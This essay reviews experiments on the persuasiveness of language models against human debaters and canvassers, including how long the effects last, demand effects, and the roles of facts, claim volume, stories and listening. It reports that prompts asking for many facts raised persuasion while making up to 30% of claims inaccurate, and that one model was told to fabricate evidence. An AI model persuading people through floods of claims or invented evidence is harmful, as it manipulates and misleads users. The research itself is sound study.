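Some of the conditions favored the AI. Everyone typed to a stranger, nobody could paste in prepared material, and the human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the elite debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it no longer beat coached debaters, so the result is better described as an advantage in typed conversation than as greater skill at arguing.

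### Up to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of the 4,055 people from the attitude studies rated the same statements. The conversation had taken place about 10 months earlier for most of them and 5 months earlier for some.

In the conversations covered by the follow-up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points but was still statistically significant.

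Two measurements are too few to show how the effect declined. It might have dropped sharply within days and then held steady, or it might have faded gradually over the year. The difference would matter to a campaign, because the effect of a conversation held the week before an election needs to last only until the vote.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5%, but the uncertainty is too large to conclude much from the difference. The margin of error for the humans' remaining effect reaches 1.9 points, which would be 26% of their original effect. The researchers had thought the AI's effect might fade faster, because long, rapid messages leave people less time to think of objections, and opinions formed with little thought tend not to last.

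By contrast, the effect on conspiracy beliefs did not measurably fade over two months. The shorter follow-up may be one reason, and the kind of belief may be another. Someone who learns why a piece of evidence for a conspiracy theory is wrong may stop relying on it, whereas people keep hearing arguments about public policy from newspapers, parties and friends. This is a guess, since neither team followed both kinds of belief.

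One result suggests that repeated conversations may not renew a fading effect. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people with a financial incentive tried to steer quiz takers towards particular answers, some right and some wrong. Claude was more persuasive for both right and wrong answers, but its persuasiveness declined over repeated interactions, while the humans' did not. Quiz takers may have learned that Claude sounded just as sure when it was wrong. Conversations about different subjects, weeks apart, might not show the same decline.

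### Are participants only being polite?

A demand effect is the tendency of participants to give the answer that seems wanted. Comparing them with a control group that had a neutral chat doesn't remove this effect, because a neutral chat, unlike a persuasive one, gives no clue about which answer is wanted.

Politeness is less likely to distort the comparison between AI and human persuaders. Both argued for the same stances, and participants did not know for certain which kind of partner they had. If politeness inflated both results by the same amount, the AI's lead of 4.6 to 8.2 points would not change.

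This protection fails if people guess that they are talking to a machine and find it easier to concede to one. Participants in Salvi and colleagues' debates recognised the AI about three times out of four, and those who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its side. That belief may have made them easier to persuade, or a well-written argument may have made them suspect an AI. When Salvi and colleagues adjusted for these guesses, the advantage of GPT-4 with personal information fell only from 81% to 70%, so the guesses explain little of it.

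Hackenburg and colleagues reply that the effect persisted, which is good evidence that it is not all politeness. But that evidence applies only to the 1.9 points that lasted. The other 11 could be real persuasion that faded or politeness that wore off.

A rough calculation from their figures can estimate how much of the immediate effect was politeness. Suppose that politeness added the same number of points, p, to the immediate effects of both AI and humans and had vanished by the follow-up, while real persuasion kept a fraction r of its size. Politeness then cancels out of the AI's lead over humans, which fell from 12.9 − 7.3 = 5.6 points to 1.5, so r is 1.5 / 5.6, or about 0.27. The AI's effect at the follow-up was 1.9 points, so its real effect at the start would have been 1.9 / 0.27, or about 7 points, which leaves about 6 for p.

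The results would also fit if politeness played no part. If both effects were real and both kept 15% of their size, the humans' effect would have been 1.1 points at the follow-up, well within the margin of error around the 0.4 points that the researchers measured. So we can't tell from the follow-up whether politeness accounted for none of the AI's immediate effect or nearly half of it. The AI's lead over humans is safer to rely on than the 13 points.

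Other evidence makes it less likely that politeness explains much of the change in reported beliefs. The conspiracy believers' change of mind lasted for two months at close to full strength. In another of Hackenburg and colleagues' studies, the AI raised more real money for charity than professional canvassers did, and people are less likely to act out of politeness when it costs them money.

### Weaker results

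Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. They found that the two were about equally persuasive, with the AI ahead by an average of 0.02 standard deviations (margin of error −0.05 to 0.09).

The models may still have been persuasive, because a difference of zero between AI and humans is compatible with both having large effects. The analysis also could not include experiments without human persuaders, such as the one on conspiracy theories.

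The evidence is also old for this field. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. The average is a fair summary of what early models could do, mostly without people being able to raise objections, so it conflicts less with the later contest against debaters than it first appears to.

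About three-quarters of the variation between the comparisons behind this average was more than chance would produce. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain it by the model, the topic and whether there was a conversation. None of these made a significant difference on its own, but together they accounted for most of the variation, with conversations showing much larger effects than single messages.

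The same combined analysis also rates the GPT-3 models as more persuasive than the GPT-4 ones, which is hard to believe. It estimates six quantities from 12 data points, and the researchers warn that it may be fitting noise. Its result for conversations is therefore weak evidence too.

The other disappointing result comes from *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism*, which reports two Australian experiments. The University of Queensland team later published them in *Nature Climate Change*, according to Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* In the first experiment, 949 climate sceptics had short conversations with ChatGPT and became slightly less confident in their views and slightly more willing to act for the environment. In the second, with 333 people, scepticism itself and support for climate policies also changed modestly.

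All of these effects were small. *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism* reports that the effect on scepticism was inconsistent between the two experiments and did not last. Extending the conversation from three rounds to six brought no further benefit. These results differ sharply from those of the conspiracy experiments, even though those also used three-round conversations with an OpenAI model and dealt with people who rejected the expert view.

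### Why the results differ

Newer models may explain part of the pattern, but the instructions matter as well. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so its human opponents wrote more than it did. The AI persuaders in the 2026 contest wrote more than five times as much per message as the debaters. A model cannot present much evidence in one or two sentences, which may be why GPT-4 without personal information did no better than a human. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

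Conversation makes a language model more persuasive, but a single message can achieve most of the same effect. In their 2025 experiment on British politics, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message instead of talking to the model. Conversation moved people 2.9 points more than the message did with GPT-4o (41% more) and 3.6 points more with GPT-4.5 (52% more). These figures imply that the messages alone moved people by about 7 points, roughly two-thirds of the effect of conversation.

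*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies on controversial American issues. Neither tailoring a message to the reader nor interacting with the reader was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The British gain from conversation is probably real, since the experiment was very large, but it may not carry over to every country or set of issues.

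The subject matters too, because a model needs something to say, but it can succeed without many ready-made rebuttals. David Rand, one of the researchers behind the conspiracy experiments, says in New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that plenty of debunking material exists for the classic theories. The team therefore tried the approach soon after two fresh events, the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, when even investigators knew little. The 1,514 participants held conspiratorial beliefs about one of these events, and New Atlas reports that the chatbot could still counter the theories. A shortage of rebuttals is also unlikely to explain the climate result, since much has been written in answer to climate sceptics.

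Mistakes may be easier to correct when people aren't attached to them. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) describes a study of 1,201 people who were already worried about the climate but had wrong ideas about which actions help. Talking to a personalised model reduced these misperceptions and made people more willing to take effective steps. These people already wanted to help and were learning how, whereas a sceptic has to concede a point to the other side.

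Strong opinions probably reduce the effect, though the evidence is patchy. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, the advantage of GPT-4 with personal information was not statistically significant on the topics where people's opinions were strongest. But the estimated increase in the odds for those topics was still 64%, not far below the overall 81%, with a margin of error from −15% to +216%. There were so few debates per topic group that the loss of significance is weak evidence that the effect shrank.

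Costello and colleagues asked participants to rate how important the conspiracy theory was to their understanding of the world. The higher the rating, the less their beliefs changed. Among those who gave the highest rating, the effect was 5.8 points, which was well under half the average for the first experiment but still statistically significant.

Strong attachment to a view may make people harder to persuade, but distance from the persuader's position seems to have the opposite effect. Lin and colleagues' chatbots influenced a candidate's opponents more than the candidate's supporters. In the 2026 contest, the AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed to the stance (the 25th percentile of agreement) and 3.7 among those who began fairly favourable (the 75th). Part of the reason is that someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points. Climate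 sceptics had plenty of room to move, so if their prior views held them back, attachment is more likely than distance to be the reason.

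## Which parts of the conversation do the persuading?

A chatbot might change a person's mind by giving them new facts, by answering their own objections, or by being patient and polite. Researchers can find out which of these matter by removing them one at a time. So far, removing the facts has weakened the effect far more than removing anything else. It is less certain whether simply using more facts makes a persuader more effective.

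### Choosing the questions

Researchers tested the value of back-and-forth before language models could argue well. *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot* (Altay, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022) gave people rebuttals to the most common arguments against genetically modified food. One group used a chatbot to select the arguments most relevant to them, while another could see all the arguments at once. Both groups became much more favourable to the food than people who read a control message, and there was no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive than the list.

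The chatbot's users tended to pick arguments that touched on their own doubts. *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines* (Brand and Stafford, 2022) reports that, for three of the four arguments, the best predictor of selecting an argument was how negative the person's starting view of it was. But people spent longer with the full list, and the change in attitudes depended partly on time spent, so the list may have compensated for being less relevant by giving people more arguments to read.

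Brand and Stafford ran a stricter test, in which everyone read about the same amount. An earlier French chatbot had raised support for COVID-19 vaccines more than a control text did, but the control text was only 90 words long, so the chatbot's users got far more information. Brand and Stafford turned the French material into 20 short dialogues on five topics, such as whether the vaccines were safe and whether their makers had rushed them. They recruited 716 British adults who had said they were against the vaccines or neutral. Each person read four dialogues, each on a different topic. One group chose which question to read about within each topic, and a computer chose at random for the other group.

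People who chose what they read were no more likely to be persuaded than people given a random selection. Across both groups, the share who said they would refuse the vaccine fell from 53% to 44%. Refusals fell by 27 among the 357 people who chose and by 39 among the 359 who did not, so random selection did slightly better, if anything. Everybody read something, so some of the fall might have happened without the reading. Brand and Stafford doubt this, because the people most opposed at the start, who had the most room to drift back towards the average, were the least likely to move.

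Different comparison groups could explain why this result seems to conflict with the success of concern-matching in the experiment on eating meat. The comparison chatbots in that experiment spent half their arguments on a subject that worried the user less. Brand and Stafford's random readers saw four of the five topics, so they had about an 80% chance of reading something on the topic that worried them most. Choosing the topics can't add much when most readers would see their main concern anyway.

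Menus are also a poor substitute for conversation, so language models allow a better test. In the British experiments of 2025, conversation with a model was more persuasive than a 200-word message. But seven exchanges with a model contain far more text than the message, so the advantage may come from replying to the person, from saying more, or both.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand made a similar comparison with 903 people who believed a conspiracy theory. A full dialogue with GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single message written for that person lowered it by 11.8, and an unrelated chat lowered it by 1.4. The single message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a margin of error from 58% to 101%. Answering further objections may help, but most of the effect doesn't require it. The model had read each person's reasons before writing the message, so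 the experiment doesn't show that a generic leaflet would work as well.

### Size, training, personal information and facts

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared possible sources of a model's persuasiveness by randomly varying which model people talked to, how it had been trained, what it knew about them and which strategy its prompt described. They used other models to count and check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, after confirming on a sample that the models' results closely matched those of professional fact-checkers.

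| What differed | Effect on persuasion (pp) | Effect on the share of accurate claims (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in initial training | +1.6 | Larger models were more accurate if later training was the same |
| GPT-4o released in March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| A second model choosing each reply (open-source models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Extra training on persuasive conversations (open-source models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
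| Information about the user | +0.4 | – |
| Information prompt instead of a plain one | +2.3 | −16 for the March 2025 GPT-4o, against other prompts |

Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than many people had feared. The two releases of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the difference in their persuasiveness probably comes from post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The March release was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are thought to be much larger.

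The researchers tried two kinds of post-training themselves. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made almost no difference. The other method used a reward model, a separate model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the user's opinion. The persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model picked one. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching the August 2024 GPT-4o. On commercial models, which had already had extensive post-training, the average gain was only 0.6 points.

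Personal information did little to make the models more persuasive. The researchers gave models a user's initial rating and the reasons for it, and in some conditions also age, gender, party and other details, but no method of using this information added more than 1 point. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, by contrast, GPT-4 clearly beat humans only when it had such information, perhaps because its replies were so short that picking the right argument mattered more. In a longer conversation, a model can cover several arguments and learn about the user from what they type.

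Of the eight prompts, the one that asked for facts and evidence moved people most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the prompt that told the model to be as persuasive as possible. The prompt for facts and evidence also produced the most claims. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with that prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. Across the prompts, each additional claim per conversation was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion.

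Newer models may make more claims even when they aren't asked for facts. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a newer model averaged 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the 2025 experiments, which used the same persuasion prompt. The conversations also differed in other ways, so the newer model is the most obvious explanation for the increase but not the only possible one.

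The extra claims were often wrong. The fact-checking model rated 81% of all claims accurate, but the information prompt cut the share for the March 2025 GPT-4o from 78% to 62%. In the combinations of model, training and prompt that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, conversations moved people by 15.9 points and contained 22 claims on average, nearly 30% of them inaccurate.

False claims could have caused the extra persuasion, since a persuader who can invent evidence can always find something convincing. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than the same model under the ordinary information prompt, but the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A comparison across all the conditions is more informative. Conditions with more inaccurate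 claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy therefore looks more like a side effect of asking for many facts than a source of persuasive power. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 facts about one policy runs out of accurate ones.

### Taking the facts away

Unlike those experiments, which added facts, the other experiment in *Just the Facts* removed them. The standard version of GPT-4 lowered conspiracy believers' confidence in their theory by 10.9 points. A second version, instructed to persuade without evidence, counterargument or reasoning, lowered it by only 3.8 points. It could still tell people that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, often asking people to think of those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11.

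The 3.8-point figure may overstate the model's effect without facts. This experiment had no neutral control group, and in the companion experiment belief fell by 1.4 points after an unrelated chat. Subtracting 1.4 from both results leaves 9.5 points with facts and 2.4 without, so the model kept roughly a quarter of its effect without them. The researchers described this condition as having no effect in the abstract of an earlier version.

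Other changes to the conversation did not detectably weaken the persuasion. Belief fell by 9.1 points when participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds, 11.9 when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, 11.6 when they told the model to inform people instead of persuading them, and 13.8 when the model kept its replies short. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so any of these changes might still have weakened the persuasion a little.

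The ban on "facts" also covered logical objections, sources and alternative explanations, and the researchers describe the forbidden material as a bundle. The experiment is good evidence that most of the persuasion comes from arguments, but it cannot show whether a chain of reasoning with no new information would persuade people as well as a list of dates and measurements.

*Just the Facts* cites a similar result from the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, in which chatbots became far less persuasive in Canada and Poland when they could not use factual claims. Facts may therefore matter beyond conspiracy theories, even though evidence can contradict a conspiracy theory more directly than a preference between two politicians.

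People don't seem to accept the facts only because they regard a machine as a neutral authority. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which 955 people had debunking conversations with a model. Their beliefs fell by similar amounts whether they knew it was an AI or thought it was a human expert. Trust does make some difference. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand combined three of their experiments, each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI added about 2 points to the effect, but the effect was still 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below the average.

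### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

If facts account for much of the persuasion, the AI might have outperformed champion debaters because it produced more of them. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in the second study of their 2026 contest by trying to make the debaters more persuasive and the AI less so.

Of the 56 human debaters, 43 first returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it, read its prompt, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. They then argued the same issues again with strangers, for the same prizes.

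Coaching changed how the debaters wrote. Their messages became 19% longer, and they made 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, a rise of 54%. Those figures imply about three claims before coaching and between four and five after it. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, but the margin of error ran from −0.5 to 2.5, so they may not have improved at all. The AI's lead fell from 6.0 points in the first study to 4.1 in the second. (The 6.0 compares the debaters only with the AI conversations in their own study, which is why it is larger than the 4.6 from the pooled comparison.)

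The other half of the test slowed the AI to the debaters' pace and cut its messages to their length. The researchers made it wait an average of 92 seconds before replying, varying the delay from message to message. Length was harder to control, because the models kept missing the word count they were given. The researchers therefore reset the target each day:

target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average message length, M is the AI's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already completed. If the debaters average 51 words and the AI has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations, the new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring the AI's final average back to 51. In practice, the slowed AI averaged 55 words.

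With the limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error from −1.7 to 1.6. The same models were 4.2 points more persuasive without the limits than with them. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings fell most, by nearly 12 points out of 100, for the strength of the AI's arguments and how much they had learned from it. Their ratings of how much they had enjoyed the conversation fell about half as far.

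This is the best evidence that the AI won by producing more text in the same time, since the researchers randomly assigned the limits on length and speed. But the limits changed both together, so the study can't show which mattered. A 92-second wait between messages gives people more time to think of objections, and may also bore them. Shorter replies have less room for everything, including examples and explanations of why a fact is relevant.

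The slowed AI and the coached debaters tied, but not necessarily by doing the same thing. The AI's conversations lasted 6.4 exchanges and the debaters' lasted 4.7, so the AI wrote roughly 350 words in total and the debaters about 280. The AI also made more than twice as many checkable claims. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should still have been more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen better claims, or persuaded people in ways that counting claims doesn't measure.

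### Three explanations for the effect of quantity

Hackenburg and colleagues then compared the average number of claims with the average persuasive effect in 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with versions of the AI. Groups with more claims tended to be more persuasive, and a fitted line accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups (R² = 0.89). They used a logarithmic scale for the number of claims, so going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40.

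When the researchers counted only accurate claims, R² fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They suggest that the number of claims matters whether or not the claims are true. The drop is weak evidence by itself, because there were only 13 groups, and groups that made many claims would usually have made many accurate ones too. But participants did seem unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

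The researchers leave open three explanations for why more claims might persuade. Each claim may add a little to the case. More claims may raise the chance of including one that a particular person finds convincing. Or people may treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without examining each one.

The idea of quantity as a sign comes from the elaboration likelihood model, an influential psychological theory of persuasion. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) uses "elaboration" to mean careful thought about the arguments for a position. Someone considering a tax reform might work out their own taxes under the new rules, or might support it because they trust the minister who proposed it. The theory calls careful thought the central route to persuasion and reliance on a simple cue the peripheral route. People think harder when the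 subject matters to them and they have the knowledge and time to do so.

In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann showed students magazine advertisements with either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens as endorsers. The quality of the arguments had more effect on students who had reason to care about the product, while the type of endorser had more effect on those who did not.

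A large number of arguments can persuade people whether they rely on a rule of thumb or weigh the arguments themselves. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) cites an experiment in which people who seemed to be relying on a rule of thumb agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) gave readers either two or six arguments, and six changed opinions more among people who expected to discuss the topic later. The writer's likeability didn't affect those readers' opinions, so they were probably weighing the arguments.

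The theory also implies that attitudes people form through careful thought should last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better than attitudes based on cues. So if the AI's long, rapid messages persuade mainly because they look impressive, the AI's effect should fade faster than that of human persuaders.

In the follow-up to the 2026 contest, the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and the effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted even better. These results are only weak evidence against the idea that quantity is just a cue, because most of the AI's effect on political attitudes did disappear. The evidence on behaviour fits that idea's prediction better, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that information-heavy conversations changed attitudes but not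 political action.

Evidence from conspiracy believers also suggests that careful thought plays a part in persuasion. In the first of the original experiments, people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to revise beliefs in light of evidence, changed their beliefs more. According to *Just the Facts*, a score one standard deviation higher went with 3.7 more points of persuasion. Participants answered the open-mindedness questions about 12 days after the conversation, so some may have described themselves as open-minded because they had recently changed their minds.

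People have trouble spotting false claims, which fits the cue explanation and the others equally well. Someone can think hard about an invented statistic and still accept it because they can't check it, and it then adds to the case just as a true one would.

Personal information added only 0.4 points, which is stronger evidence against the idea that persuasion depends mainly on finding the one claim that suits a person. If that were so, knowing more about the person should help a great deal. The idea could still be right if a person's age, party and stated reasons are poor clues to what will convince them.

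### Why 13 groups do not settle the cause

Each of the 13 points behind the R² of 0.89 is an average over at least 179 fact-checked conversations, and averaging removes most of the differences between people. The number of claims therefore does not explain 89% of the variation in how much individual participants changed their minds. The R² for human persuaders alone was also 0.89, but the studies included only four classes of human persuader, and a line will often fit so few points closely.

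The groups also differed in much besides the number of claims. The AI wrote more words than the humans and replied faster, and the different models had their own styles. Hackenburg and colleagues analyzed word count and number of claims together, and found that the number of claims had the stronger link with persuasion. They also checked whether AI and human persuaders would be equally effective if they made the same number of claims. Humans were 0.9 points less persuasive than an AI making as many claims when the slowed AI was left out of the data, and 1.4 points more persuasive when it was included. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the second was close, and it is consistent with the puzzling result that the debaters tied despite making fewer claims.

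The 2025 experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers assigned prompts at random. But a prompt that asks for facts also changes the tone and structure of what a model writes. It doesn't help every model either, since the information prompt made GPT less persuasive in the later comparison of Claude and GPT.

The short replies in *Just the Facts* are the clearest case of fewer claims not reducing persuasion. They used about half as many words and made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2. At the 2025 rate of 0.3 points per claim, 8.5 fewer claims should have reduced persuasion by about 2.6 points. Instead, the short version was an estimated 2.7 points more persuasive than the standard one, with a margin of error from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more. The 2025 rate may not apply, because the subject and the method of counting claims were different. The benefit of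 extra claims may also shrink once a person has heard the most relevant ones, as the logarithmic scale in the 2026 analysis implies.

To isolate the effect of quantity, an experimenter would need to randomly assign the number of claims while keeping the model, pace and message length the same. Messages with fewer claims could use the extra space to explain each one more fully. Separately varying the claims' relevance would help show whether people treat quantity as a cue or weigh each claim. Irrelevant but impressive facts should persuade people if quantity is a cue, and should do little if people weigh each claim.

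## What do human persuaders use besides argument, and does it help them?

Besides giving reasons, good canvassers and counsellors listen, tell stories, try to be likeable and sometimes offer help afterwards. When researchers have tested these techniques separately, most of the techniques have made people think better of the persuader without changing more minds. Personal stories are the main exception. Friendship might be another, but nearly all the experiments used strangers.

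### What an argument leaves out

Hunter lists things besides rational argument that affect persuasion, including who the persuader is, the choice of words, the listener's personality, appeals to emotion and some psychological techniques. Three of those techniques (reciprocation, consistency and social proof) are also among the six principles of influence that the psychologist Robert Cialdini made famous in the 1980s. The other three are liking, authority and scarcity. The table combines the two lists and adds other means, such as practical help.

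| Means | Everyday example | Cialdini's principle |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | A patient takes a tablet because a doctor recommends it | Authority |
| Likeability | A shopper buys from the stallholder who jokes with them | Liking |
| An existing relationship | Someone tries climbing because an old friend asks them to | Liking |
| Favours returned | A shopper buys the cheese after accepting a free sample | Reciprocation |
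| The example of others | A family picks the busier of two restaurants | Social proof |
| Small commitments | A resident who signed a petition agrees to put up a poster | Consistency |
| Limited supply | A collector buys a print because few are left | Scarcity |
| Voice and presence | A reluctant volunteer says yes when the organiser asks in person | – |
| Stories | A driver slows down after a neighbour describes a crash | – |
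| Emotion | A charity's film moves a viewer to donate | – |
| Practical help | A friend books the first class and drives you there | – |

Some of these methods can become arguments. Hunter suggests telling people who follow the crowd that most of the population voted in the last election, and telling people who follow rules that voting is their duty. Both statements are reasons, so a chatbot can use them. But it can't give people a free sample, visit them at home, or rely on a friendship that goes back to school.

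According to Hunter, much of the software for changing behaviour consists of diaries, games and reminders, which give practical help but either assume that users already accept the case for changing or leave that case implicit. By contrast, a system that only argues may convince someone to exercise but leave them to work out how.

Designers doubted early on that argument would be enough. In *Persuasive Argumentation in Human Computer Dialogue*, Andrews, De Boni and Manandhar (2006) proposed a program to encourage physical activity that had two layers, one to plan the argument and another to make small talk and win the user's trust. In support, they cited an evaluation of an automated telephone adviser in which the patients who benefited less complained that it lacked empathy and that they did not feel in control. These complaints are weak evidence for the design, because people who get little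 out of a program may find more fault with it.

### Stories on the doorstep

The strongest case for going beyond argument comes from deep canvassing, in which campaigners hold long, non-judgemental conversations with voters about a divisive subject. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) reports three experiments with 230 canvassers and 6,869 American voters.

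The first took place in 2018 and concerned immigrants without legal status. Voters had joined a seemingly unrelated series of online surveys. Canvassers then knocked on their doors and held one of three conversations. In the full version, they asked for the voter's opinion, told a story about an immigrant they knew (or about themselves, if they were immigrants) and asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion. They also corrected common misconceptions and explained why they supported more welcoming policies. The short version kept the corrections and arguments but left out the stories. The third was a placebo that lasted about a minute and had nothing to do with immigration.

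The full conversation raised support for welcoming policies by 0.09 standard deviations compared with the placebo, averaged over surveys up to six months later. The share of these policies that people strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. The short conversation had no detectable effect.

This doesn't quite show that the arguments did nothing. In a direct comparison, the full conversation beat the short one by 0.06 standard deviations. That leaves about 0.03 of the full conversation's effect for the arguments alone, which is too little for the experiment to distinguish from zero. The full conversation also lasted 11 minutes on average, compared with 5 for the short one, so voters who had it got about twice as much attention as well as the stories. Kalla and Broockman credit the non-judgemental exchange of stories, and they may well be right, but a stricter test would have filled the extra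 six minutes with more arguments.

Their explanation is that people resist arguments to protect their self-image, because giving way means admitting a mistake and can feel like falling for a trick. Arguments are also easier to answer than stories. Someone who hears that immigrants are only a small share of the population can reply that immigrants will still compete for jobs, but a story about one person's life has no obvious rebuttal.

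The second experiment dealt with prejudice against transgender people. Some canvassers played a video on their phones in which a transgender woman describes how a restaurant manager tried to make her use the men's toilet and other customers stepped in. Other canvassers played the video and also swapped personal stories with the voter. Prejudice fell by 0.09 standard deviations with the video alone and by 0.08 with the added stories, compared with a placebo. No group heard only arguments, so the experiment can't show that stories work better than arguments. But it suggests that the story needn't be about the persuader or anyone the persuader knows. A language model could therefore use other people's stories, even though it has no life of its own to describe.

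Stories also worked by telephone, though less well. In the second and third experiments, the effects persisted after the researchers showed voters an opposing advertisement partway through the follow-up surveys. But Kalla and Broockman mention an experiment on abortion in which stories failed.

These effects are all small. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 to 25 points, 0.09 standard deviations is about 2 points. However, the averages include people who ended the conversation early, and the voters had no reason to connect the surveys with the canvasser. In the 2026 contest, the AI's effect had shrunk to about 2 points after five to ten months, so a doorstep conversation and an AI chat may have similar lasting effects, though the subjects and countries differed.

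### Is it the story or the listening?

Deep canvassing combines storytelling with sympathetic listening. *Listen for a change* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of each. Professional canvassers held video conversations of about 10 minutes with 1,485 people in the United States, again about immigrants without legal status. The researchers randomly decided whether the canvasser would tell a persuasive story and, independently, whether the canvasser would listen attentively and without judgement.

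The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and these effects lasted at least five weeks. The canvasser's listening made people think better of the canvasser and think more about what they heard, but it did not make the canvasser more persuasive.

Listening seems to have lowered people's defences, since they liked the canvasser more and thought harder, but their opinions moved no further. This fits poorly with the usual advice to persuaders, which is that listening opens people's minds by lowering their defences.

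### Does arguing put people off?

Motivational interviewing, a counselling method that William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed, avoids confrontation. The counsellor asks open questions, reflects the answers back and encourages clients to argue for change themselves.

*Designing Persuasive Dialogue Systems* (Nguyen and Masthoff, 2008) criticised automated health advisers for relying too heavily on argument and advice. In its comparison, people perceived a dialogue based on motivational interviewing as more persuasive than two based on argument, though a dialogue can seem persuasive without changing anyone's plans.

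A later experiment found something similar. Linwei He (2024), in *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot*, randomly assigned 229 smokers to one of two chatbots. One used motivational interviewing. For example, when a smoker worried about stained teeth, it replied that the smoker wanted to look and smell good and could see that smoking might get in the way. The other was confrontational. It gave unrequested facts and advice, and challenged excuses such as the belief that smoking only in company does little harm.

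Smokers rated the interviewing chatbot higher overall, mostly because they found it more pleasant and understanding, but there was no evidence that it motivated them more to quit. Both groups reported a stronger intention to quit afterwards, though without a control group it is unclear how much of that the chatbots caused. The conversations took about 15 minutes in total, and giving up smoking usually takes much longer. A more likeable chatbot could still help over several months if smokers are more willing to go back to it.

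The evidence that pure argument can do harm comes from a Dutch program promoting plant-based diets. *Convincing Conversations* (Zaal, Mills and colleagues, 2017) tested it on 280 people, all of whom first read about the benefits of such a diet. The control group got only this information. Another group also got replies to their main reasons for eating meat, such as that it is too tasty to give up. Two other groups got the information, the replies, and questions from motivational interviewing, such as how motivated they were on a scale from 0 to 10 and what would raise the number.

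On a seven-point scale, attitudes towards a vegan diet averaged 5.10 in the argument-only group and 5.44 in the control group, a statistically significant difference. The average was 5.59 in the group with the fullest set of interviewing questions. Answering people's reasons for eating meat may have annoyed them, which would fit Chalaguine and colleagues' survey, where direct counterarguments were unpopular with meat eaters. But the analysis compares attitudes only after the conversation, so part of the gap may have existed beforehand.

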